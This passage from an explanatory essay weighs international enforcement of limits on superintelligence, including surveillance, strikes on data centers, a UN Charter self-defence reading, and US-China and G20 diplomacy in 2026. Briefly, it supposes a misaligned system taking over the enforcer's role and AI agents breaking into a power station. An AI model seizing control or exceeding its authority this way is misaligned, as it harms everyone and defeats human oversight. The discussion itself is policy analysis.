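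### One dominant enforcer

A single actor far ahead of everyone else could forbid dangerous projects abroad and use its own AI to watch for them, without having to persuade a council or fear equal retaliation. Supporters of a pivotal act have this scenario in mind.

A might need an enormous lead to enforce limits on a foreign power. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an advantage that lets a country subdue others but not overcome their nuclear weapons from a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome those weapons too. With the smaller advantage, A could close a data center in a weak country, but it would risk nuclear war if it tried the same in B. A would need a strategic monopoly to enforce a limit on every power.

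A would also have to know what everybody else was doing. At first, watching large data centers might be enough, but as methods improved, A would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of researchers, perhaps by reading a large part of the world's private messages. A government with that ability could just as easily use it against its critics.

A would also have to build the kind of system it wanted to forbid. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China could see the site by satellite and would not wait patiently for the result. A large fraction of the top researchers the project needed would also be Chinese nationals. If the project succeeded, nobody could remove the enforcer, and if its system was misaligned, the system itself would be the enforcer.

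### Can building AI at home be aggression?

If B attacked A's data centers, A would say it had only been training software in its own buildings, and B would say A had put B's survival at risk. People could reasonably disagree about which of them started the conflict.

The first reason to resist A is that its project endangers people who never consented to the risk. If the project has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the expected toll is 80 million, and many of those people live in countries that had no say. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Even a perfectly obedient system could threaten B if it let A reshape the world according to A's values. Many people would rather fight than accept that, whatever A promised.

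On the other side, inventing something is different from using it to conquer. A would still have to turn its system into weapons and deploy them, and B could respond then. Industrialization gave some countries huge advantages, but their rivals did not normally treat building factories as an attack. A would not break any existing norm just by outgrowing B. A right to bomb whatever might make a neighbor too strong could justify attacks on almost any successful economy.

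International law mostly favors A. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a country's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The draft agreement stretches this right, arguing that self-defense may require acting before an attack because superintelligence could be so dangerous and arrive so fast. Only countries that signed would have accepted this reading, so a country that stayed out could fairly call a strike on its data centers aggression.

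Much of the dispute depends on how much warning B would get. If A would need several years to go from a dangerous system to dominance, B could wait for a hostile act and still have time to respond. If superintelligence would follow within two weeks, waiting for clear proof would amount to accepting A's dominance. Fear can also make a threat look more urgent than it is. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. It held back, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have never fought a nuclear war. That is only one case, though, and AI differs from a bomb in that it might design its own more capable successor.

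### Could enforcement be worse than the danger?

Enforcing a limit would give the enforcers great power. The draft agreement provides for monitoring chips and researchers, and it would let two governments lead a council that could recommend attacks on other countries. Scher and colleagues accept that this power could be abused, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous because a private company may build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, openness, and control shared among several countries.

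The reply is convincing if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and people can control it. If AI progress is about to stall, the world would get the surveillance without needing the protection. American and Chinese officials might restrain each other, but they would also share an interest in keeping India or Europe from catching up. The agreement also wouldn't remove the temptation to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

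The other fear is war. Scher and colleagues answer that frightened governments will protect themselves with or without a treaty, and that clear rules make misunderstandings less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar case for publishing how each side would escalate. Such rules would probably prevent some accidents, but a leader might also find it easier to order a strike that was already legitimate under a treaty.

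The draft cites Stuxnet, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for Protective Actions. These offer little reassurance because the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, which Iran and Iraq did not. Nobody knows how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on its most valuable industry.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have not agreed to anything close to these schemes. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, with the next round due in November. They also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. ABC News' *China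 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

A hotline could prevent a dangerous mistake. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power station, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered an attack, but the hotline would not have stopped the company from building those agents. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the agreement a good first step but notes that reporting an incident helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Requirements tied to release would still not cover a system that A kept for its own use.

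Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

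Experts disagree about how much to ask of these talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published in July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices instead of negotiations like those on nuclear arms. The exchange would cover shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, and leave out export controls on chips. They also want senior officials to bring real technical experts, after a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. This approach is more likely to produce results soon, but leaving out chips would remove one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for a limit on development. Shortly before the Washington summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) warned against relying on the two leaders for a slowdown, but also against ruling one out.

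Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called for nations to agree that humans must always stay in control of it. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, according to "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026).

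The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the two countries that matter most. But its list of commitments includes no limit on what a country may train at home and no penalty for breaking a promise, and the G20 has no inspectors or courts of its own. The independent checks could supply some of the information any enforcer would need if they let foreigners into AI laboratories. If each government chose its own checkers, other governments would learn only what it wanted them to know.
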